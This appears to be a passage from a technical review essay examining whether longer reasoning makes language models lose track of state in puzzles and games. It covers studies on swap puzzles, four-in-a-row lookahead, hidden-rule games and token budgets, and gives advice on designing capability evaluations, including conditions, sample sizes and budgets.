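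### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, ICML 2026) makes the strongest claim that long reasoning causes models to lose track of state. It states that their failure on puzzles with exact states "is *caused* by extended reasoning".

The main test gives the model a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target order. The model may only swap neighbouring items, and it must write out each swap and the resulting list. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. The 5,000 puzzles had depths from 1 to 60, and the study covered twelve models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

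On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone. With access to a program that finds the shortest solution, they solved 76% to 94%. The table shows how GPT-4o's accuracy changed with depth, including when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning.

| Depth | Written reasoning | Encouraged to reason longer | With the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5% | 88.2% | 94.2% |
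| 11–20 | 64.5% | 65.3% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 43.7% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 26.2% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 14.1% | 86.7% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 6.8% | 82.3% |

The "deterministic horizon" is the depth at which accuracy with written reasoning falls to 50%. It ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen 2.5 7B to 31 for o3-mini.

Guo and colleagues use two measures to find where a model loses track of state. One, the step to first error, is the first point where the list the model writes differs from the one its own swaps would produce. In one of their examples, the list starts as 3, 1, 4, 2, 5. The model swaps the first two items and correctly writes 1, 3, 4, 2, 5. It then swaps the second and third, which should give 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but writes 1, 4, 2, 3, 5, so the first error is at the second swap.

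The other measure is the overlap between the states the model claims and the true ones:

overlap = (states in both sets) / (states in either set)

Excluding the starting list, the sets share one of three states after the two swaps above, so the overlap is 0.33. In the study, average overlap fell from 0.83 at depth 5 to 0.45 at depth 20 and 0.04 at depth 50.

This measure ignores the order of the states, which can hide an error. In the example, the model next swaps the third and fourth items and writes 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, but the true list is now 1, 4, 2, 3, 5. Both sets contain the same three lists, so the overlap rises to 1 even though the model's current list is wrong. The step to first error does not have this problem.

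To explain the decline, Guo and colleagues propose that the chance of an error rises at every step:

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L

Here ε₀ is the error rate at the start, and γ/L is the amount by which it grows per step. For GPT-4o they estimate 2% and 0.1 percentage points. The chance of getting through d steps without an error is then at most about

exp(−ε₀d − γd²/2L)

At 30 steps, the predicted success rate is exp(−0.60 − 0.45), or 35%, and GPT-4o solved 34% of puzzles at that depth. If the error rate stayed constant at 2%, success would fall to 50% at about 35 steps. Because the error rate rises, success falls to 50% at 22 steps instead.

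The researchers attribute the rise in the error rate to attention. As a trace grows, the model spreads its attention over more text, so less of it reaches the tokens that record the current state. In five open models, accuracy was lower when attention was more spread out, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. These correlations are weak evidence of a cause, because attention spreads and accuracy falls as a trace gets longer in any case. The researchers calculate that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the rise. They attribute the rest to weaker attention on the key tokens, which they did not measure separately.

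### Does the decline come from the reasoning?

Depth in this study is the number of swaps in the puzzle, which a model can't reduce by thinking less. Comparing 40-swap puzzles with 20-swap puzzles therefore compares a harder task with an easier one. To separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of difficulty, the experiment would need a condition in which the same models answered the same puzzles without writing intermediate states, but every condition uses either written reasoning or the solver.

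The solver's results can't show whether longer reasoning causes failure, because the program does the search and the tracking, and the model mostly has to call it and copy the solution. The solver also has an advantage at every depth, even below 10 swaps, where Guo and colleagues' own theory predicts that reasoning helps.

Two results suggest that longer reasoning does not cause the failures. First, prompting the models to reason longer raised accuracy by about one point in all twelve, whereas a harmful effect should have lowered it. This evidence is modest, because such a prompt may not lengthen the traces much. Second, the four models built for reasoning (o3, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) scored 37% to 42% on the deep puzzles, while the other eight scored 17% to 35%. These are not matched pairs, but if extended reasoning caused the failures, we would expect the reasoning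 models to score lower.

Deeper puzzles also use longer lists, because a list of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and point to other tasks in which the size of the state stayed fixed. GPT-4o's 50% point was 21 steps for a simple machine that moves between a few states and 23 for a logic circuit, close to the 22 for the list puzzle. List length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole decline, but like the list puzzle, those tasks were not tested without reasoning.

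The overlap figures suggest that models lose track early in large puzzles. At depth 20, the models' claimed states included 59% of the true ones, or about 12 states if the trace was about as long as the shortest solution. At depth 50, they included 7%, or between three and four states. The number of matches can't fall within a single trace as the model writes more, so the drop must come from comparing different puzzles. This implies that models lost track much sooner in the large ones. The Apple team saw something similar in the Tower of Hanoi.

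Errors also came in clusters. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would the selection problem, because hard puzzles contribute more errors after both correct and wrong steps.

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points on puzzles with up to 10 swaps but by only 0.9 points on those with more than 20. They see this as a sign of a limit in the architecture, but one small model and one training set can't establish that. The small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write a running result followed lists of up to 128 rearrangements.

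Other models have gone far beyond 31 steps on other tasks. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and o4-mini solved most Checker Jumping puzzles that take 195 moves. With the values fitted to GPT-4o, a 195-step run would be error-free about once in ten billion attempts. These comparisons are loose, because additions can go in any order and o4-mini had help from voting and from states written out at regular points. Still, they show that 19 to 31 steps is not a general limit on written reasoning. Guo and colleagues call the figures rough indicators, and describe those for the reasoning models as lower bounds because these models were run at medium effort.

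### Lookahead that barely affects the move

A long trace may also neither help nor hurt. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how much of a model's written lookahead influences its move in four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square of a 4 × 9 board. The prompt showed the current board every turn, so the models did not have to reconstruct it.

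Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games, and full reasoning traces were available for 14 of the models. GPT-5 converted 9,696 traces into search trees. A branch containing a model's move, the opponent's reply, and the model's next move has a depth of three. The average depth of the deepest branch ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves across models. Earlier research estimated that human players search four to six moves deep, but it inferred this from their choices instead of reading it from a trace.

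Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from its tree. One formula worked backwards from the end of every branch, assuming that each player picks the best option, as a chess engine would. A "myopic" formula scored only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic formula predicted better for every model. When only one formula was right, it was the myopic one 1,236 times and the other 512 times.

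This could be a coincidence of the formulas, so the researchers also edited the traces of three models and had each model choose a move again. The table shows the share of turns on which the move changed.

| What remained in the trace | Change in move, three models |
|---|---|
| Everything except the final decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Also without the chosen move's branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| Chosen branch restored, first step only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
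| Deeper steps restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

Removing the trace's largest branch about a move the model had not chosen changed the decision at most 1.2% of the time. The trace therefore affects the decision, but almost entirely through the paragraphs about the chosen move and its immediate consequences.

A model might look ahead, conclude that a move is strong, and then state that conclusion in a paragraph about the move alone. Deleting the lookahead afterwards would change little, even though it had shaped the conclusion. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need to reread its deeper analysis, but the analysis may still have been useful.

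Ignoring deep branches may be sensible, since Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's predicted positions could become less reliable the further ahead it looks. If so, weak state tracking within the reasoning trace would be one reason for shallow planning, even when the model can see the real board.

These results do not show that longer reasoning made play worse. With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B built larger search trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. Across models, win rate rose with the number of candidate moves considered, and search depth did not help predict win rate after controlling for that number.

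*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also traces failures to an early choice. Its agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts. When the agent chose whichever step looked most promising at that moment, it often took a wrong turn at the start and rarely recovered. When its first step was forced to be correct, it performed as well as a version that looked ahead. In this task, most of the loss in performance came from mistakes made before the agent had a long history to track.

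### Games with hidden rules

Some studies report lower scores for thinking models. In *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models short records of play from variants of chess, poker, dice and blackjack and asked them to work out the rules. The chess variant had eight kinds of piece and a board with 8 to 15 squares a side. Some pieces followed normal rules, and others had special ones, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

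Most models found more than 90% of the normal rules. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. The gaps were similar in the other games.

The pairs are poorly matched, however. The study compared DeepSeek-V3 with a much smaller 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Grok-2 with Grok-3-Mini. GPT-4o also judged whether each proposed rule, including its own, was correct. The models received the whole record in one prompt, so the task was a static problem of finding rules and required little tracking of a changing state.

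A second experiment is better evidence that length did some harm. Telling the reasoning models to stay within 1,000 tokens improved accuracy moderately in all four games. Adding a fixed sequence of reasoning steps and worked examples usually helped more. The extra text was harmful partly because of what it contained. The most common error, which the examples targeted, was applying arithmetic to things like card suits and piece positions. It accounted for 40% to 61% of failures, depending on the game and model.

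Jin and colleagues also offer a theory of why reasoning can go on too long. They write the error after step k as

eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε

where α is how well the current sub-question targets what the model still has wrong, γ is how far the model revises its belief, and ε is random noise in the answer. A well-aimed step shrinks the old error but adds some noise. They argue that the total error falls to a minimum and then rises, so there is an ideal number of steps. But if α, γ and the amount of noise stay constant, a falling error levels off and never turns back up. The rise has to come from steps that are badly or unevenly aimed, so the theory does not make length harmful in itself.

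Wang, Wang and colleagues got the opposite result in rock-paper-scissors, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly predicted far more of rule-following players' moves in reasoning mode than in chat mode. Their comparison is more informative about reasoning than Jin and colleagues' pairs because it used two modes of one model.

### Palindromes with and without thinking

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) did use the same model in both modes. Its tasks include counting the letters in a string and checking whether it reads the same in both directions. Qwen3.6-27B judged 800 strings with zero, one or four solved examples in the prompt.

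| Solved examples | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Thinking helped when the prompt had no examples but hurt when it had some. With four examples, the model recognised 91% of true palindromes without thinking and 77% with it, and it almost never accepted a false one in either mode. The loss therefore seems to come from combining thinking with examples, not from thinking alone. Gemma 4 31B scored about the same in both modes on the four easiest tasks.

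A palindrome stays the same while the model checks it, so the model has no changes to track. The result shows that thinking can lower scores on static problems too, so a lower score in a game doesn't prove that the model lost track of the state.

### What happens when testers raise the budget

"Inverse scaling" means that accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found little sign of it on standard arithmetic tests, so the researchers designed tasks to bring it out. Their results show that it can happen, but not how often, because the tasks were chosen to produce it.

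The results in *BeyondBench* (2025) are more typical of static problems. On its easier algorithmic tasks, raising the reasoning budget from the lowest to the highest setting took GPT-5-nano, which had the most room to improve, from 52% to 96%. GPT-5 and o3 stayed near 97%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro slipped from 90% to 88%.

In interactive tasks, gains from longer reasoning usually level off, and declines are less common. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports one of the clearer declines, for a Gemini-based agent working on websites. Across three runs, its success rate rose from about 24% with 256 thinking tokens to 32.5% with 8,192, then dropped to about 26% with 16,384. When the model chose its own amount of thinking, it reached 32.1%, so it seems to have avoided excessive thinking without a fixed limit.

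*How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that an agent's success rate plateaued at high reasoning effort. Moving from no reasoning to low effort slightly improved results while reducing the total number of tokens. Raising effort from low to high increased the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. The maximum setting used more tokens without a measurable gain, and 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same.

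A little reasoning can reduce total token use by preventing failed attempts. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where agents solve a series of tasks with tools, more reasoning raised one agent's share of completed episodes from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder version. In the harder version, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 13,300 tokens per solved task at low effort and 11,700 at high effort, including those spent on failures. Each setting covered only 20 episodes, but the increase from 10% to 90% is too large to be noise.

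*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested a skill closer to state tracking. Agents had to operate a computer while other agents gave outdated or contradictory reports about its state. Across 600 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 13.8% at low effort, 17.0% at medium and 20.8% at high. At the same three levels, Claude Opus 5 passed 23.5%, 25.3% and 25.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 21.3%, 23.8% and 22.8%. The standard errors were almost two points, so the small drops from medium to high effort could easily be chance. The agents could inspect the computer, so Sonnet's gain may come from checking the state more carefully instead of remembering it better.

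Raw error counts can also mislead when the budget changes how often a model acts. In the bomb game *Sanzaru*, thinking with a cap of 4,096 tokens raised the number of episodes that ended in a wrong action from 97 to 109, out of 216. The researchers concluded that the first increase in budget did not make actions more accurate. But the number of teams that never acted fell from 71 to 36, and among teams that did act, the success rate rose from about 30% without thinking to 37% with it.

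## What this means for capability evaluations

Evaluators can underrate a model if they run a long game with thinking turned off, with a cap that cuts the reasoning short, or with software that deletes the reasoning after every move. They can overrate it if they assume that a large gain from thinking on static problems will hold over a hundred moves.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much evaluations with tight token limits can underestimate models. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), the best models could usually complete cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks that take about 14 hours when given 50 million. Tight limits reduced performance most on the longest tasks, because agents need more tokens for work that takes people longer.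 In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. These limits cover all the tokens an agent uses, so the gain comes from extra work of every kind, not only from longer reasoning.

Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, warn of the opposite error. One-shot tests can make a model look more competent than it is, because the model never has to update a state as new information arrives. They can also hide small errors that would add up over a long game.

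### Thinking settings differ between companies

Madur ran five models with each company's ordinary controls and counted the reasoning tokens per answer.

| Model | "Instant" setting | "Thinking" setting | Average reasoning tokens when thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No thinking | Budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | No effort | Medium effort | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Minimal | Low | 532 |
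| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Off | On | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Off | On | 2,639 |

On short moral dilemmas, GPT-5.5 wrote far less at "medium" than Gemini did at "low", though a chess game would probably produce longer traces and might change which model writes more. Comparing two models' gains from thinking therefore mixes the effect of turning thinking on with the effect of how much each model writes. Comparing two settings of one model avoids this, and logging the tokens used in each answer lets evaluators check how much the settings differed.

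Giving every model the same token limit does not make their scores comparable either. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) tested nine models on seven sets of conversations and limited most replies to 1,024 tokens. On Multi-IF, which tests whether a model follows instructions over several turns, the four models without thinking scored 65% to 75%, while four of the five thinking models scored 26% to 34%. The limit may well have caused much of that gap, although the models also differ in other ways.

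The researchers then switched thinking on in two of the non-thinking models and raised the cap to 4,096 tokens. Each model's average score rose by about one point, but the results on individual tests varied more. Qwen-3.6-27B gained 15 points on a safety test but lost 16 on Multi-IF. The loss could mean that the model ignored instructions after thinking, or that it still reached the token cap before finishing its answers. Counting the cut-off answers would help distinguish these explanations.

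A model's score also depends on how the tester combines results across turns. On the same Multi-IF conversations, GLM-5 scored from 7% to 95%, depending on whether the researchers took the worst or the best result within and across turns. Taking the worst turn resembles a chess rule under which one illegal move loses the game. Averaging the turns penalizes occasional mistakes much less.

### The same state in a different form

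For each model, Wong and colleagues changed only how the prompt presented the state and the history. They used a three-disk Tower of Hanoi; Messenger, a game about delivering a message while avoiding an enemy; and BabyAI, a grid world with tasks such as opening a door or picking up an object. In one comparison, the model saw either the history of its moves or a short summary that it rewrote after every step. A score of 1 means the model completed the task.

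| Model | Task | Full history | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | Tower of Hanoi | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Tower of Hanoi | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | Messenger | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Messenger | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | BabyAI, opening a door | 0.80 | 0.40 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt showed the current position in both conditions, so the summary added no information about where the disks were. It probably helped by removing clutter. In the other games, some summaries left out details such as the distance to each object. Weaker models sometimes wrote that they had picked up an object when they had not, and then stopped, treating the task as finished.

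The researchers also had a program write error-free summaries for the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the program's. A test that relies on a model's own notes therefore partly measures the quality of those notes. The small model LLaVA-Phi3 fell from 0.20 with the full history to zero with the program's summary, so some models can't use the state even when it is given to them correctly.

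Changing the notation also had large effects. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 on the Tower of Hanoi when sentences described the pegs, 0.27 when the prompt listed them as a data structure such as "A": [2,1,0], and 0.22 when it used a grid of numbers. If a model misreads the notation, it doesn't get all the information about the state that the tester meant to provide. In chess, it would be sensible to check first that the model can name the piece on a given square.

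In BabyAI, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked up the right object in 24% of runs with a text description, 68% when it first drew its own map, and only 16% when the researchers supplied a correct map. They conclude that drawing the map helps because it makes the model reason about where things are, though they add that the supplied map's layout may have been unfamiliar. Thinking could help in the same way when the model is shown the current state, by leading it to restate what it sees. Evaluators therefore can't attribute such a gain to planning alone.

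These experiments were small, with only five runs for the largest models in some games. The drop from 0.80 to 0.40 in the table is based on ten runs per condition, and the paper does not mark it as significant. With a summary, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.98 on the Tower of Hanoi in one experiment and 0.65 in another, although the scores within each varied by only a few hundredths. This difference is unexplained, but something else in the setup probably changed. Testers can guard against this by running all the conditions together with the same code.

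### A test with six conditions

Suppose a tester has 50 chess games that no model can have seen in training. The tester gives the model both players' moves one at a time, tells it to keep track of the position, and allows it to reply only with the word "ready". After moves 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the tester makes two copies of the conversation, much as in the forked Hangman games. The tester asks for the full position in one copy and a legal move in the other, then continues the original conversation without either question.

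The model only observes the games, so they are identical in every condition. If it chose the moves, the games would soon diverge, and a condition that led to bad play might produce shorter games or simpler positions. The fixed reply stops a non-thinking model from writing out the board in its visible answers. At the two test questions, the model may give only the position or the move.

Thinking can be on or off, and the tester can show the position every turn or give only the moves. When thinking is on, the software can also keep or discard the reasoning traces from earlier turns, which makes six conditions in total. The last column gives invented results for legal moves after move 40.

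| Thinking | Position | Earlier traces | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Shown | None | 80% |
| On | Shown | Discarded | 90% |
| On | Shown | Kept | 90% |
| Off | Moves only | None | 40% |
| On | Moves only | Discarded | 60% |
| On | Moves only | Kept | 85% |

When earlier reasoning traces are discarded, thinking adds 10 points in games where the position is visible and 20 points in games where only the moves are given. The extra 10 points are the best estimate of how much fresh reasoning helps the model reconstruct the board. Keeping the traces adds another 25 points in the moves-only games and nothing in the others, which suggests that the model uses its earlier reasoning as a record of the position.

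Always discarding the reasoning traces when testing the moves-only games would underestimate performance by 25 points for a setting that keeps them. A tester who always showed the board would see 90% and might wrongly expect the same score when the model sees only the moves.

Two more conditions would directly test whether results on static problems carry over to games. The tester would put all the moves up to move 40 in one prompt and ask the same questions, once with thinking on and once with it off. If thinking added 45 points in the single prompt but only 20 in the turn-by-turn game with discarded traces, the static result would overstate the benefit in the game by 25 points.

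The observer test doesn't measure whether a model chooses good moves, so the tester would still need complete games for that. Some models may also write very little when they only have to reply "ready". A poor result with kept traces would then show that the model did not keep a record, but not that it was unable to.

### Separate kinds of failure

A single success rate can make two very different models look alike. Suppose a thinking model and a non-thinking model are each asked for the position after move 40 in 50 games. The thinking model gets 25 right and 5 wrong, and reaches its token limit in the other 20. The non-thinking model gets 25 right and 25 wrong. Both score 50%, but 83% of the thinking model's finished answers are correct. That figure may overstate its accuracy, because the unfinished games were probably harder. With enough tokens, it could score anywhere from 50% to 90%,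 and only a rerun with a higher limit can narrow the range.

The tester should therefore count cut-off answers, illegal moves and wrong positions separately. The last two need separate counts because a model can find a legal move without knowing the whole board, as the blindfold chess results showed. Reading some of the transcripts also helps. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test records that found refusals and faulty tool use as well as genuine failures by the models.

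Evaluators should plot each count against the move number, because small differences in accuracy per move may only show late in a game. A model that misunderstands the notation will do badly from the start, while one that loses track of the game state will get worse as the game goes on. A fixed token cap can cause the same decline, because a model that rebuilds the board from the first move needs more tokens every turn. If cut-off answers become more common when accuracy falls, the cap is a likely cause.

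### How many games

For n games with a success rate of p, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured rate, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model succeeds in half of 50 games, the standard error of its success rate is √(0.25/50), or about 7 percentage points. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of 10 points, because both groups add noise. A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so with 50 games per group, a 15-point gain would be weak evidence that thinking helps.

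Measuring the tracking effect takes even more games because it is the difference between two gains, which involves four conditions. With 50 games per condition, its standard error is 14 points, too large for the tester to detect the 10-point effect in the invented results. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 400 games per condition.

Using the same games in every condition makes the comparison more precise, because some games are hard for the model in any mode. Suppose a model passes 12 of 50 games only with thinking and 4 only without it, and gets the same result in both modes on the other 34. The gain is 8 games, or 16 points, with a standard error of about 8 points, compared with about 10 if each mode were tested on different games.

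Checking 50 games at five moves each gives 250 results, but they are not independent, because a model that gets a bishop's position wrong at move 12 may still have it wrong at move 30. UniDial-EvalKit handles the same problem by randomly sampling whole conversations, not single turns, when it calculates its margins of error.

Repeating the same few games is also a poor substitute for adding new ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its tasks six times. Among tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, its GPT-5 agent succeeded in all six runs on about a third and failed in all six on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. More runs of the tasks in those two groups would have added little information.

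### Choosing a token budget

In mid-2026, AISI said that it tests models at several budgets and reports how the results change. It is also working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more tokens still let a model complete harder tasks. A score that is still rising at the highest budget is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A METR note on metrics (2026) likewise treats performance as a function of the money, time or tokens used.

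*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends reporting scores across a range of budgets, describing the rules of the test in full, and comparing generations of models at the same budgets. Its experiments ran models at high effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and a separate limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt.

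They chose 16,000 because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, reportedly peaks there. Those questions are static problems, so the figure may be wrong for a game where the model must rebuild a long history. Their software also replaced older turns with a summary once the input passed 130,000 tokens. In a moves-only game, the summary could lose the position, and a larger total budget would not restore it.

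For the chess test, a tester could start with the longest games and keep doubling the per-turn token cap until almost no answers are cut off and the score stops rising. This can be expensive. In an earlier post, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens raised success on its cybersecurity tasks by about the same number of points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last.

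Dividing a larger token budget among several attempts sometimes works better than using it all on one long run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually did worse than independent fresh attempts. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting tokens among separate attempts worked best on question sets and worst on tasks where the agent's actions change a lasting environment. Fresh attempts don't suit games well, because a player usually can't replay a lost game.

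### The bare model or the whole system

Testing the model alone is the right way to find out whether it can track state. If software keeps the state, as it could on the ARC-AGI-3 demo games, even a perfect score doesn't show that the model followed the game. Results for the model alone are also easier to compare over time, because tools change between tests.

The argument for testing models with tools is that people use them that way. Someone who builds a chess assistant will connect it to a board, and someone who misuses a model for hacking will let it save files and run code. A safety evaluator who tests a model only without tools could therefore miss what it can do with them.

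However, adding tools does not always raise the score. UniDial-EvalKit tried four memory systems that store a conversation outside the model and retrieve parts of it. On MemoryCode, where a model must follow coding instructions scattered through a long history, Gemma-4-31B scored 45% with the whole conversation in its input and at most 25% with a memory system. One of these systems, HippoRAG, raised Qwen-3.6-27B's score on questions about a user's preferences from 65% to 74%, but with HippoRAG's original prompt the score was only 23%. A bad result with a tool may therefore come from the tool or its instructions.

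The most informative approach is to test the model alone, the model with plain-text notes, and the model with every tool users would have. With notes, the tester should grade the notes as well as the moves. A wrong note shows that the model has lost track of the game, while a correct note followed by a bad move points to a problem with planning or with using the note.

### What time horizons measure

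METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length here is the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time or number of steps the agent takes, so the measure differs from the horizon length used for sequences of moves. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

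Most of METR's tasks involve software, where much of the state is stored in files. An agent that has forgotten what a function does can open the file, and one that is unsure whether an earlier change worked can run the tests, much as a chess player can look at the board. A time horizon of several hours on these tasks therefore does not mean that a model could follow a chess game for that long from the moves alone.

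Some of the state is still outside the files. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. Its typical long task is more like fixing a complex system where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. The files show the latest version of the code but not necessarily the failed attempts, so the agent has to remember those or write them down. A long time horizon is therefore some evidence that an agent can keep a project on course, but it doesn't show how much of the state the model keeps in its own text.

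METR warns against applying a time horizon measured on one kind of work to other kinds. In a January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because the models had trouble seeing the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

An evaluator could measure how much agents rely on rereading files by running the same software tasks in two versions. In one, the agent could reopen any file. In the other, it could edit and run the code but would see each file only once, so it would have to work out the current contents from its own record of changes.
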